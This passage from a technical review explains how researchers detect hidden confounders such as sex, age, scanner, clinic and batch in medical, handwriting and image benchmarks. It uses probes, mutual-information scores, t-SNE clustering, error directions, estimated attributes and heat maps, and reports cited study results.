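Souza, Winder and colleagues, in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, used a variant that replaces only the last layer of the network. They trained a network to detect Parkinson's disease from brain scans of 867 patients and 1,013 healthy people at 41 centres. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained a new linear layer to predict sex, centre or scanner model. The new layer can only combine features that the network already computes, so this amounts to a linear probe. On 402 test scans, the results were:

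| Predicted | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (original network) | 2 | 74% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |
| Centre | 41 | 71% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |

The embedding contains information about sex, but the probe's 75% accuracy overstates how much, because 262 of the 402 test scans came from men. Answering "male" every time would be right 65% of the time. The probe recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women, for a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. The disease classifier had a similar overall accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 74.5%.

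Random guessing would name the right centre about 2% of the time. Always naming the largest centre would do better, but it could not correctly identify roughly 20 different centres, as the probe did. All the accuracies may be slightly too high because Souza and colleagues report that they kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on the test scans.

Men made up 63% of both the patients and the healthy people, so recognising sex would not help predict the diagnosis. Recognising the centre would help, because the share of patients differed between centres and one centre contributed only healthy people. The probe cannot show whether the disease classifier used the centre.

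### Age in pen strokes

Researchers can also train a classifier on the input rather than on a network's embeddings. Castrillón, Acien and colleagues recorded people writing and drawing on a pen tablet for *Characterization of the Handwriting Skills as a Biomarker for Parkinson's Disease* (2019). The participants were Parkinson's patients and two groups of healthy people, one about as old as the patients and one much younger. The researchers calculated features such as the pen's speed and acceleration from each task and averaged the classifiers' scores over 16 tasks.

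| Comparison | People | Mean ages | Accuracy | Guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and young controls | 55 and 45 | 60 and 24 | 96.9% | 55% |
| Patients and elderly controls | 55 and 49 | 60 and 63 | 81.7% | 53% |
| Elderly and young controls | 49 and 45 | 63 and 24 | 97.2% | 52% |

The last row, which contains no patients, shows that pen strokes can separate healthy people in their sixties from healthy people in their twenties almost perfectly. A classifier that detected only age could therefore have matched the 96.9% accuracy for patients and young controls, so that result is not evidence that the classifier detected Parkinson's disease. With elderly controls, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower.

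The 81.7% accuracy may partly reflect sex, because 35 of the 55 patients were women, compared with 22 of the 49 elderly controls. Labelling every woman ill and every man healthy would correctly classify 62 of these 104 people, or 60%. A classifier would have to recognise the writer's sex from the strokes, which is possible but error-prone. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Online Handwriting Text Classification*, Mehralian, BabaAli and Gorgan Mohammadi (2023) identified writers' sex with 79.9% accuracy on a different collection with equal numbers of men and women. With that error rate, the accuracy formula gives about 56% for a classifier that used only sex, so sex can explain little of the 81.7%.

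How accurately a model can predict age also depends on the task. Writing the alphabet separated healthy old and young people with an accuracy of up to 88.3%, but drawing a spiral reached only 73.4% with the best set of features. The drawings in HandPD, the Brazilian dataset, are spirals and meanders. Its patients were about 14 years older than its controls, a much smaller gap than the 39 years between Castrillón and colleagues' two control groups. Its images are also scans or photographs of paper, which do not record the pen's speed. So a model would probably predict age from HandPD less accurately than the 97.2% suggests, but only a test on HandPD could show how much less.

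### Handedness and the majority guess

Mehralian and colleagues also predicted handedness, using IAM-OnDB, a collection of English sentences that 221 people wrote on an electronic whiteboard. They first trained networks without labels to fill in missing pieces of pen strokes, then trained further layers to classify the writers. Five versions of the system identified handedness with accuracies from 92.70% to 96.13%.

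Only 20 of the 221 writers were left-handed, so always answering "right-handed" would be correct for 201 of them, or 91%. The lowest of the five accuracies is less than two points above that. Two of the networks scored 90.3% and 90.8% when Mehralian and colleagues trained them without the stroke-filling step, no better than always answering "right-handed".

Mehralian and colleagues recommend the F1 score as a more reliable measure for such uneven groups. However, their figures fit only if they calculated F1 for right-handers, the larger group, in which case it has the same weakness as accuracy. Calling all 221 writers right-handed would give an F1 of 95.3%, compared with 96.1% to 98.0% for the five systems. An accuracy of 96.13% with an F1 of 98.00% also implies that right-handed writing made up about 95% or more of the scored data, perhaps because some people wrote more than others. The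 best system would then be less than two points better than always answering "right-handed", if it was better at all.

An earlier study of the same collection, which Mehralian and colleagues cite, selected equal numbers of left-handers and right-handers and reached 84.66% accuracy. This figure is lower, but it is better evidence that pen strokes reveal handedness, because guessing would score only 50%. The estimate is still very uncertain because there were so few left-handers.

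A Bangla study published in November 2026 avoids this problem by design. Prappo, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-independent handedness identification from offline Bangla handwriting under controlled acquisition*, recruited 21 left-handed and 21 right-handed people, who each wrote eight paragraphs. Everyone used pens and paper from the same supply, and the researchers photographed all the pages in one session with one phone, alternating between the groups. They kept all of a test writer's pages out of training and reported balanced accuracy. Their main results were:

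| Information given to the classifier | New writers | New writers, ink density and brightness removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of edges and amount of ink in each part of the page | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Embeddings from three networks trained on everyday photographs | 69.5–72.0% | 52.0–61.0% |
| Shape of the strokes only | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Overall brightness of the photograph | 66.4% | – |

The second row is a probe in the strict sense. The three networks had learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs and had not been trained on handedness, yet their embeddings helped to predict it. An embedding can therefore reveal an attribute even if the network did not learn that attribute for any purpose. This is a reason not to infer from Souza and colleagues' results that sex helped their network detect Parkinson's.

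To check whether chance could explain the results, Prappo and colleagues shuffled the handedness labels among writers 999 times, giving all of a writer's samples the same label, and repeated all the training each time. None of the shuffles reached 77.4%, so the p-value was 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. For stroke shape, the p-value was 0.09, meaning about one shuffle in eleven did at least as well as the real labels. Its balanced accuracy of 61% could easily be due to chance with only 42 people.

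Shuffling does not protect against differences in how the researchers photographed the two groups, because such differences would correlate with the label. Prappo and colleagues therefore tested the brightness of the photographs separately. Its score of 66.4% looked suspicious, but they traced much of the signal to the ink. Right-handers' strokes were darker in the middle than left-handers' strokes of the same width, possibly because right-handers press harder on the pen. The difference did not follow changes in the lighting during the session. If the difference comes from the writing rather than the camera, removing brightness also removes a real sign of handedness, and 64.5% is an underestimate. Someone auditing a single benchmark may not need to determine the cause, because a model could exploit either one.

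The researchers also flipped test images from left to right, since a classifier that relies on stroke direction should do worse on mirror images. The stroke-shape classifier fell from 60.8% to 48.2%, but the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.066). They trained another version on both original and mirrored writing so that it could not use direction, and it still reached 57.9%, so direction contributed only about three percentage points.

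Finally, they measured the effect of dividing the data by image. Balanced accuracy for single paragraphs rose from 59.1% to 94.2% for stroke shape, and from 67–70% to 91–95% for the embeddings. Stroke shape alone was enough to identify, without error, which of the 42 writers had written a paragraph, so a probe needs the same protection against identity leakage as a diagnostic model.

### Sex, age and race in tissue samples

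These handwriting studies involved a few hundred people at most. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for demographic traces in 1.3 million routine pathology slides, which are thin slices of stained tissue examined under a microscope. The slides came from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. A frozen network converted each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers. The researchers then trained a separate model for each organ and attribute, which learned how much weight to give each tile and combined the tiles into a prediction. These models serve the same purpose as a linear probe but are more flexible.

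| | Sex | Age group | Self-reported race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs tested | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| Mean AUC | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Lowest and highest organ | 0.594–0.970 | 0.545–0.882 | 0.526–0.793 |
| Mean AUC after balancing the groups in training | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Mean fall in AUC within similar diagnoses | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Cramér's V between diagnosis and attribute, by organ | 0.028–0.500 | 0.043–0.309 | 0.043–0.224 |

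For age (six groups) and race (five), the AUC is an average of how well the model separates each group from all the others. The model identified people aged 20 to 34 and those over 75 more easily than the middle-aged, and its AUC for the mixed racial category "Other" was only 0.538.

The model predicted sex best from stomach tissue, with an AUC of 0.970. Pancreas tissue had the lowest AUC for all three attributes, but it also had the fewest cases, at 925, so its low scores may reflect too little training data rather than a lack of information in the tissue. The number of cases doesn't fully explain the differences between tissues, because thyroid tissue gave an AUC of 0.931 for sex with only 3,322 cases.

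The age results may be inflated because some patients appear in both the training and test data. Chen and colleagues split the data by patient for sex and race, but by case for age, because a patient can move into another age group between visits. The inflation is probably small, since the average patient had only 1.27 cases.

A more serious concern is that disease rates differ between demographic groups. For example, people aged 20 to 34 supplied 30.3% of the cases in a group of diagnoses dominated by fibroadenomas, which are benign breast lumps, compared with 10.2% of all breast cases. A model that recognised a fibroadenoma could predict that the patient was young, even if healthy tissue looked the same at every age.

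Chen and colleagues converted the wording of each diagnosis into an embedding and grouped similar diagnoses into clusters, separately for each organ. They then used Cramér's V to measure the association between the clusters and each attribute. The highest value was 0.500, for sex in lymph nodes. One likely reason is that doctors often remove lymph nodes to check whether breast cancer has spread, and most of those patients are women.

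They also recalculated the AUC within clusters, so that the model had to distinguish between people with similar diagnoses. If it had relied mostly on the mix of diagnoses, its AUC should have fallen sharply, but the mean falls were only 0.010 to 0.022. As a check, assigning cases to clusters at random changed the mean AUC by less than 0.001. For sex and race, the AUC fell most where Cramér's V was highest, from 0.960 to 0.927 for sex in lymph nodes and from 0.793 to 0.762 for race in skin. For age, ovarian tissue had the highest V and the second-largest fall, from 0.850 to 0.788.

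In another experiment, they trained new models on sets of cases from the same diagnosis cluster, with one case from each demographic group. The mean AUC for sex fell from 0.822 to 0.697. Almost all of this fall came from other changes in the training procedure, not from controlling for diagnosis, because the mean AUC also fell to 0.702 when they formed the sets without regard to diagnosis.

The mix of diagnoses evidently explains only a small part of the models' ability to predict demographic attributes. However, the clusters are broad, so two people in the same cluster may still differ in the stage of their disease, their treatment or the reason for the biopsy. Chen and colleagues suggest possible traces in the tissue itself, such as skin pigment for race, but did not test which features the models used. A model may therefore be able to recognise sex, age or race from the tissue slides in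 a benchmark, even though no person would notice them. Whether this can inflate a score depends on how closely these attributes are associated with the benchmark's label.

### Scoring utility and detectability together

Drenkow and colleagues built this second condition into their method, G-AUDIT, which scores every recorded attribute for utility and detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, and computing it requires only a table of the two. Detectability is MI(*A*; *Â*), the mutual information between the attribute *A* and *Â*, a network's prediction of *A* from the input. The researchers obtain these predictions by cross-validation and adjust both scores for chance agreement, which depends on the number of possible values.

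The table below gives the results for the 25,331 skin images. The last column is the F1 score of a last-layer probe, like the one Souza and colleagues used, on a network trained to tell malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.583 |
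| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.624 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 |

The year and the dimensions of the image rank above age and sex on both scores. These attributes probably indicate which clinic or camera the image came from, and clinics differ in how many malignant lesions they see. Drenkow and colleagues resized all the images to the same dimensions before the test, so the networks must have recovered the original size from other traces, such as the sharpness or framing of the picture. An audit limited to demographics would have missed the most likely shortcuts in this dataset.

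A probe's score can mislead on its own. In the table, sex has the third-highest F1 but a detectability of only 0.168. It has two possible values, so guessing would give an F1 of around 0.5, and a probe that is right about 74% of the time removes only about 17% of the uncertainty. Even perfect recognition of sex would barely help here, because its utility is 0.003.

An attribute can inflate a score only if it has both utility and detectability, as in the accuracy formula for the voice study. Ranking attributes by detectability alone would put skin colour well above age, while a ranking based only on utility would not show how much harder age is to exploit than the year.

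An attribute's detectability is harder to measure when the label also affects the input. In the invented voice study, 80 of the 100 cases and 20 of the 100 controls were old. Suppose that the disease left a trace in the voice but age did not. A network could detect the disease, predict "old" for everyone who was ill and "young" for everyone else, and be right about 160 of the 200 people. Age would then appear detectable even though the network had detected only the disease. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train a separate network for each label, so that detecting the disease no longer helps to predict age.

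They then pool the predictions, which could partly reintroduce the problem. A network trained only on cases would always predict "old" and one trained only on controls would always predict "young", so the pooled predictions would again be correct for 160 people. Calculating the mutual information separately for cases and controls would avoid this.

Separating the data by label is wrong when the input determines the label, because it can create an association that doesn't exist in the full data. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of injuries and disease, which can both cause death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, even if the two are unrelated among patients in general.

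The two scores have no natural threshold. A utility as low as 0.05 corresponds to agreement about 63% of the time for a yes/no attribute and a label that is equally often yes and no. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark, which a network could not miss, to the skin images and varied how closely it agreed with the label. They trained a network on each version and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because real attributes are harder to read than the mark and their association with the label is unlikely to reverse completely.

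A sound dataset can still produce high scores. An attribute that helps cause the disease, for example, will have high utility, so someone who knows the subject has to judge the result. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it would miss combinations like the old men and young women in the earlier example, and it can test only recorded attributes.

### Authors' demographics in text

Drenkow and colleagues also applied the method to 5,201 short extracts from hospital notes, labelled for whether doctors had used stigmatising language about a patient. For two of the three types of language they examined, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But the specialties were closely tied to demographics. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that recognised the specialty would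 therefore learn something about the patient's sex or race.

Text can reveal attributes of its author as well as of the people it describes. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) trains simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, on embeddings of Reddit comments by authors whose attributes are known. The classifiers often did better than a naive guess, and gender and age were easier to predict than personality.

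Large language models can make such inferences without additional training. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer students' gender and first-language background from their essays. Its accuracy was between 86% and 96% for gender and between 75% and 87% for language background. These figures exclude essays for which it answered "uncertain", so they overstate how much the essays reveal. If a model gave an answer for only 50 of 100 essays and was right about 45 of them, its accuracy would be 90%, but it would have correctly inferred the attribute for only 45% of the essays. The share of native speakers also affects how to interpret the accuracy for language background, as the share of right-handers did in IAM-OnDB.

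Mistakes about authorship provide less direct evidence. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise who had written a text, then tested them on texts by people who were not among the possible answers. Every answer was therefore wrong, but the classifiers tended to choose someone who shared the true author's demographic characteristics. For non-native speakers of English, this tendency was stronger when all the non-native authors in the training data had the same first language. The classifiers may have picked up traces of a particular first language more than a general difference between native and non-native writing.

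A model may also predict an author's age correctly from a pattern that holds only in some collections of text. Older people often write more formally, so a model that recognises formal writing can predict age fairly well from ordinary text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) uses texts that go against this stereotype, such as formal writing by a teenager, and finds that six leading language models misjudge the writers' ages. Detectability measured on one collection may therefore not carry over to another. A model could still infer age from formality, however, in a benchmark where older authors do write more formally.

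## Finding an attribute that nobody recorded

Contingency tables, demographics-only baselines and probes all need the attribute's values, so they can't detect an age skew if nobody recorded the speakers' ages. But age still affects the recordings, so researchers can look for unexplained groups in the data and then work out what the members of each group have in common.

### From clusters to a table

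The search usually goes as follows:

1. Run every input through a network that did not learn from the benchmark's labels, and save the embeddings. A network trained on the labels would tend to group people by label.
2. Group similar embeddings with a clustering algorithm, or project them onto a two-dimensional picture and mark the clumps.
3. Look at or listen to samples from each cluster and guess what they share.
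4. Ask people to annotate the suspected attribute for a random subset, without telling them anyone's cluster or label.
5. Cross-tabulate cluster, attribute and label.

Suppose that a voice dataset has 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, and their embeddings form two clusters. The voices in cluster A sound older, so annotators judge the age group of 50 people from each combination of cluster and label:

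| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 700 people, 45 of 50 judged old | 300 people, 45 of 50 judged old |
| Cluster B | 300 people, 10 of 50 judged old | 700 people, 10 of 50 judged old |

Scaling up gives about 690 old people among the cases and 410 among the controls, so age alone has an AUC of about 0.64. Cluster membership alone has an AUC of 0.70, so age cannot fully explain why cluster A contains more cases. The rest of the difference could come from the disease itself or from something else that nobody recorded, such as the type of microphone.

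### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Researchers often use t-SNE for the projection. For each person *i*, it converts distances in the original embedding into similarities:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance from person *i* to person *j* and the sum covers everyone except *i*. It then arranges points on a page so that similarities between the points match these as closely as possible. The method chooses σᵢ separately for each person, so that everyone has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.

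Because of this choice of σᵢ, a cluster's size in the picture is a poor guide to how varied its members are. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, the σᵢ of its points will be about ten times as large, so the two can look the same size.

Gaps between clusters can mislead too. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that strongly separated and very weakly separated data can produce the same picture. This is because adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose people in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and people in different clusters are 3 units apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44. The second distance is now only 4% larger than the first, instead of three times as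 large, but t-SNE produces the same picture.

Small changes in the data can also produce very different pictures. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. The resulting arrangements varied widely depending on the changes. In another experiment, adding a single point at the centre of a dataset hid two real clusters. Outliers often ended up inside the main clusters, which could hide a few children in a dataset of adults.

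Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays clusters that are well enough separated in the data, but a cluster in the plot doesn't prove that there is one in the data. UMAP, an alternative to t-SNE, also builds its picture from each point's neighbours. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Chari and Pachter, who found that both methods often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters in gene-activity data from single cells. Changing the perplexity and the random starting positions is an easy first check. Annotating examples for the suspected attribute is a better one, because the attribute should be about equally common inside and outside a cluster that is an accident of the projection.

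### Removing an attribute that is already known

The most obvious clusters may reflect something the researchers already know, such as which hospital supplied each scan. *Conditional t-SNE* (Kang, García García and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of t-SNE that discounts a known attribute so that other patterns become visible.

The method multiplies the similarity between two points in the picture by a larger number if they share the known attribute than if they do not, then compares the result with their similarity in the data. For two groups of equal size, the recommended setting gives multipliers of about 1.99 and 0.01. If the known attribute is the hospital, two people from the same hospital no longer need to be close together in the picture to count as similar, so the hospitals stop forming clusters.

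Kang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 people from a US census dataset with six attributes. Ordinary t-SNE grouped them by combinations of gender, ethnicity (white or other) and whether they earned more than $50,000. After the researchers removed gender and ethnicity, two clusters remained, which corresponded to income.

They also applied it to embeddings of 500,000 Facebook users, based on the pages and groups they followed. The original clusters mostly reflected where people lived. After they removed region, a cluster of people interested in horse riding appeared, who had previously been scattered. To identify what the members of a cluster had in common, they trained a simple classifier to separate them from everyone else and looked at which features had the largest weights. This requires features with names, such as the pages people follow. With images or sound, someone usually has to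 inspect the samples.

Removing one attribute also removes anything that coincides with it. In the merged COVID-19 X-ray collections, for example, removing the diagnosis would also have hidden much of the age gap between patients and controls.

### Positioning and sex in spine scans

In *Detecting Unforeseen Data Properties with Diffusion Autoencoder Embeddings using Spine MRI data*, Graf, Hunecke and colleagues (2024) searched for hidden differences in scans of 11,186 participants in a German health study. They trained a network without labels to compress each image into an embedding and rebuild the image from it. They then plotted the embeddings with t-SNE and coloured the points by sex, age, weight, height, date and scanning centre.

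Neck scans from some centres unexpectedly formed separate clusters. The researchers outlined these clusters by hand, trained a classifier to recognise them, and applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influence a network's output. The heat map highlighted the back of the neck. The researchers found the cause by averaging 1,000 images from each cluster. In the Essen cluster, the whole body appeared about 43 mm higher in the image than elsewhere. In clusters from Neubrandenburg and Mannheim, the scanner's neck support held the neck at a different angle.

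Nobody had recorded these differences in position, but the centres were recorded, and colouring the points by centre made the pattern easy to interpret. If a benchmark took its patients from Essen and its controls from other centres, a model could identify many of the patients by their position in the image.

The embeddings also separated men from women, although radiologists would not be confident of identifying a patient's sex from a spine scan. A classifier trained on the embeddings identified sex with 98.8% accuracy. Depending on the part of the spine, between 1.9% and 3.7% of the images were grouped with the other sex in the embeddings. Graf and colleagues checked these cases and found the recorded sexes were correct.

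These exceptions were not random. For 34 people, all three scans fell in the cluster of the other sex, when chance would predict fewer than one such person. Networks trained to recognise sex also did worse on these people. An auditor who used the clusters as a substitute for sex would therefore get a nearly correct table, but the errors would concentrate on people with particular anatomical features. If those features were related to the disease under study, even these few errors could matter.

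### Counting cells

In *It's easy to fool yourself* (Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2019), the hidden signal was the experimental batch rather than a property of the people. The researchers trained networks to recognise two diseases from microscope images of cells. They first made t-SNE plots of the images using embeddings from a network trained on everyday photographs. In both datasets, the images clustered by batch.

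One dataset contained images of motor neurons with and without a mutation that causes amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The two types of cell were otherwise genetically identical, so age, sex and ancestry could not distinguish them. A neural network told them apart well, but a model that knew only the number of cells in each image did about as well. The network's heat maps supported the explanation that it was relying on cell count, because they highlighted empty areas when it correctly identified healthy cells.

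Venugopalan and colleagues treat cell density as a confound, but it could partly be an effect of the disease if the mutation kills neurons. Even then, the network's score would be poor evidence that it had found a new visible sign of ALS, since counting cells did nearly as well.

The other dataset contained skin cells from 12 people with spinal muscular atrophy and 15 healthy people of similar age, race and sex. The researchers repeatedly held back one patient and one healthy person for testing. The network did better than chance on 11 of the 12 pairs. The exception was the only pair whose cells both came from the same laboratory, which suggests that the network had been using differences between laboratories. The evidence is limited, because a single random failure would have fallen on this pair 1 time in 12. But the example shows why datasets matched on demographics still need to be checked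 for other differences.

### Searching through a model's mistakes

Clusters reflect whatever varies most in the data, which may be unrelated to the label. Another approach is to examine a model's mistakes. In the invented voice study, someone who listened only to the ill speakers that the rule "old means ill" missed would notice that they all sounded young.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues automate this comparison in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022). They run a trained model on held-out images and convert the images into embeddings with CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. For each label, they train a linear classifier on the embeddings to separate the images the model got right from those it got wrong. The classifier's weights define a direction in the embedding space, from easy images to difficult ones. The researchers inspect the images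 at either end and look for captions whose embeddings align with that direction.

They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, with a model that classified faces as "old" or "young":

| | Share of the class | Share of the model's mistakes in that class |
|---|---|---|
| Women labelled "old" | 39.5% | 55.0% |
| Men labelled "young" | 31.6% | 57.1% |

These figures imply that the model's error rate was about 1.9 times as high for old women as for old men, and about 2.9 times as high for young men as for young women. Gender is also associated with the label, as the rule "men are old and women are young" has an AUC of about 0.64 in this dataset. The error direction identified the less common gender in each class more reliably than the model's confidence did.

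In a version with a stronger association between age and gender, the training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The model was about 90% accurate on old men but 54% accurate on old women. Old women and young men made up a third of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely mistakes.

The captions were less precise. The top three for mistakes in the "old" class all described a "young woman", for example one with heavy makeup. The gender was correct, but the people were old. The researchers had also built the candidate captions from a list that included "man" and "woman". An attribute missing from such a list cannot appear in the result, so the images are still worth looking at.

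A group can have many errors without a confound. Jain and colleagues showed that the same method also finds groups that are just scarce in the training data, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. Telling scarcity from a confound requires a table of the attribute against the label.

The method also works only if the shortcut fails for some of the people tested. If every case were old and every control young, a model that recognised age perfectly would make no mistakes, so there would be no direction to find. The method is therefore least useful where the confound is strongest, unless researchers can add test data from another source.

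### Estimating the missing attribute

Once researchers suspect an attribute, they may be able to estimate it for the whole dataset instead of annotating everyone. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,135,082 skin images from 29 public datasets in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*. Skin type was missing for about 97% of the images. Their atlas, Skinmap, uses linear probes trained on the images with recorded attributes to predict the attributes of the rest.

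The completed data suggest that only 5.8% of the images show the two darkest of six skin types, and only 3.0% show children. The probes were much less accurate on an outside dataset, PAD-UFES-20, than on held-back images from the atlas:

| Attribute (measure) | Held-back images from the atlas | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (F1) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Age (R², the share of variation explained) | 0.74 | 0.40 |
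| Skin type (F1) | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Gröger and colleagues argue that the estimates are sound partly because they resemble the recorded data. For example, 2.8% of images with a recorded age showed children, compared with 3.0% after estimation. This is weak support, because a probe tends to reproduce the proportions in its training data. A comparison with five dermatologists on 150 images is more convincing, because the dermatologists agreed with the model more than with one another.

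Errors in an estimated attribute usually make a confound look weaker. Suppose that an estimate of age group in the invented voice study is right 77% of the time, for cases and controls alike. The true shares of old people are 80% and 20%, but the estimated shares are 66% and 34%, and the AUC for age falls from 0.80 to 0.66. In general, if the estimate is right with probability *r*,

estimated difference = (2*r* − 1) × true difference.

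If researchers have annotated a random subset, they can measure *r* and correct for the error. Here, dividing the estimated difference of 0.324 by 0.54 recovers the true difference of 0.6.

The correction fails if the errors depend on the label. Suppose that half of the cases and half of the controls are old, but the disease makes 40% of the young cases sound old. The estimate would then classify 70% of the cases and 50% of the controls as old, falsely suggesting that age is a confound. Researchers should check the estimate separately for cases and controls.

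Small groups need special care because even a fairly accurate probe can overcount them. Suppose 300 of 10,000 images show children and the rest show adults. A probe that correctly labels 90% of the children but also labels 3% of the adults as children will count 561 children, almost twice the true number.

### Comparing datasets by estimated profile

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, use estimated attributes to compare whole datasets. They applied FairFace, a model that predicts age group, gender and race from a face, to twenty datasets of facial expressions. They then compared the share of people in each demographic group:

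similarity = Σ min(*p*, *p*′),

where *p* and *p*′ are a group's shares in the two datasets. The result is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with no groups in common. For example, JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women, and ADFES, a Dutch collection, had a similarity of 0.91 for age, 0.36 for gender and 0 for race.

The same measure can reveal a confound within one dataset by comparing the people who have a given label with everyone else. In the invented voice study, the similarity between cases and controls is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. In the expression datasets, the average was 0.91, so demographic differences between expressions were fairly small. The true differences may be larger, because random errors in FairFace's predictions would make the groups look more alike. But if FairFace more readily classified smiling faces as female, it could create a false association between women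 and happiness.

Some errors are visible because a dataset's true composition is known. FairFace classified some of the Japanese women in JAFFE as Southeast Asian, and some people in iSAFE, a dataset of Indian people, as not Indian. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues argue that using one model for every dataset gives all the demographic profiles similar biases. That helps, but the model's error rate could still differ between sharp studio photographs and blurred images from the internet.

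### Why heat maps often miss an unsuspected signal

A heat map seems more direct because it requires no attribute values or clusters. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heat maps and two other types of explanation expose a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They trained models to rely on an artificial signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

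The maps generally highlighted the tag when an image contained it, but they also tended to do so for models that did not use the tag, so a user could wrongly conclude that a model relied on it. When the images did not contain the tag, the maps gave no indication of it. The maps also did not reliably reveal that a model relied on the blurred background, which is much harder to see than a tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model that classified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The median ratings for the models that relied on a spurious signal were:

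| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but no method led them to reject the faulty models unless they had been warned. Even then, only the method based on named concepts did so, and it requires the user to name the suspected signal in advance.

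Age and sex, like blur and unlike a hospital tag, often leave traces in an image that people may not be able to see. When Graf and colleagues made heat maps for the networks that recognised sex, the maps highlighted the whole spine and did not show which features mattered. The same method had located the difference in neck position because that difference appeared in a specific part of the image. In the ALS study, the heat maps were useful because the researchers had other evidence pointing to cell density.

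### Recent tests of automated discovery

Newer methods try to find and name hidden groups with less human inspection. Researchers usually test them on datasets with a known problem and report Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the known problem group. *GH-ESD* (2025) compares several methods on three datasets:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
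|---|---|---|---|
| FD | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24–0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32–0.54 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56–0.62 |

Methods for finding unrecorded attributes have been tested on Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++. In Waterbirds, the problem groups are water birds pictured on land and land birds pictured on water. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender in that dataset, so CelebA is the only one of the three with a demographic confound. The methods did well on Waterbirds and CelebA but much worse on NICO++, which has more complex combinations of objects and surroundings. A good score on a simple benchmark therefore gives little assurance that a method will find an unknown attribute in a new dataset.

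Two methods produce descriptions in words. *S²COPE* (2026) examined 29,967 skin images, some of which contain coloured stickers associated with benign lesions. It produced descriptions such as "green circular patch" without any information about the stickers. Filtering by these descriptions found 83.4% of the images with stickers, and 95.5% of the images selected contained one. However, the researchers used known sticker labels to choose which descriptions to filter by. Without those labels, a person would have had to recognise which descriptions mattered. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the probabilities that a model outputs, so outsiders could use it to audit a model they cannot inspect. Its test of hidden groups used Waterbirds, where the confound is easy to see.

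Unrecorded attributes appear to be harder to find in medical images. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained chest X-ray models to associate medical devices, such as tubes, with the absence of a collapsed lung. They then looked for the problem with a version of Domino, which groups images by their embeddings, true labels and predictions. Precision@10 was 0.57 using the images alone and 0.64 with the scans' technical metadata added. For comparison, 47% of all the misclassified images contained a device.

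Words such as "tube" and "line" stood out in the reports for the groups that the method found, which would give an auditor a useful lead. But Liu and colleagues allowed up to five groups in each run and reported the one with the highest precision. To choose that group, they had to know which images contained devices, and an auditor looking for an unrecorded attribute would not know this.

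## Testing whether the model relies on the attribute

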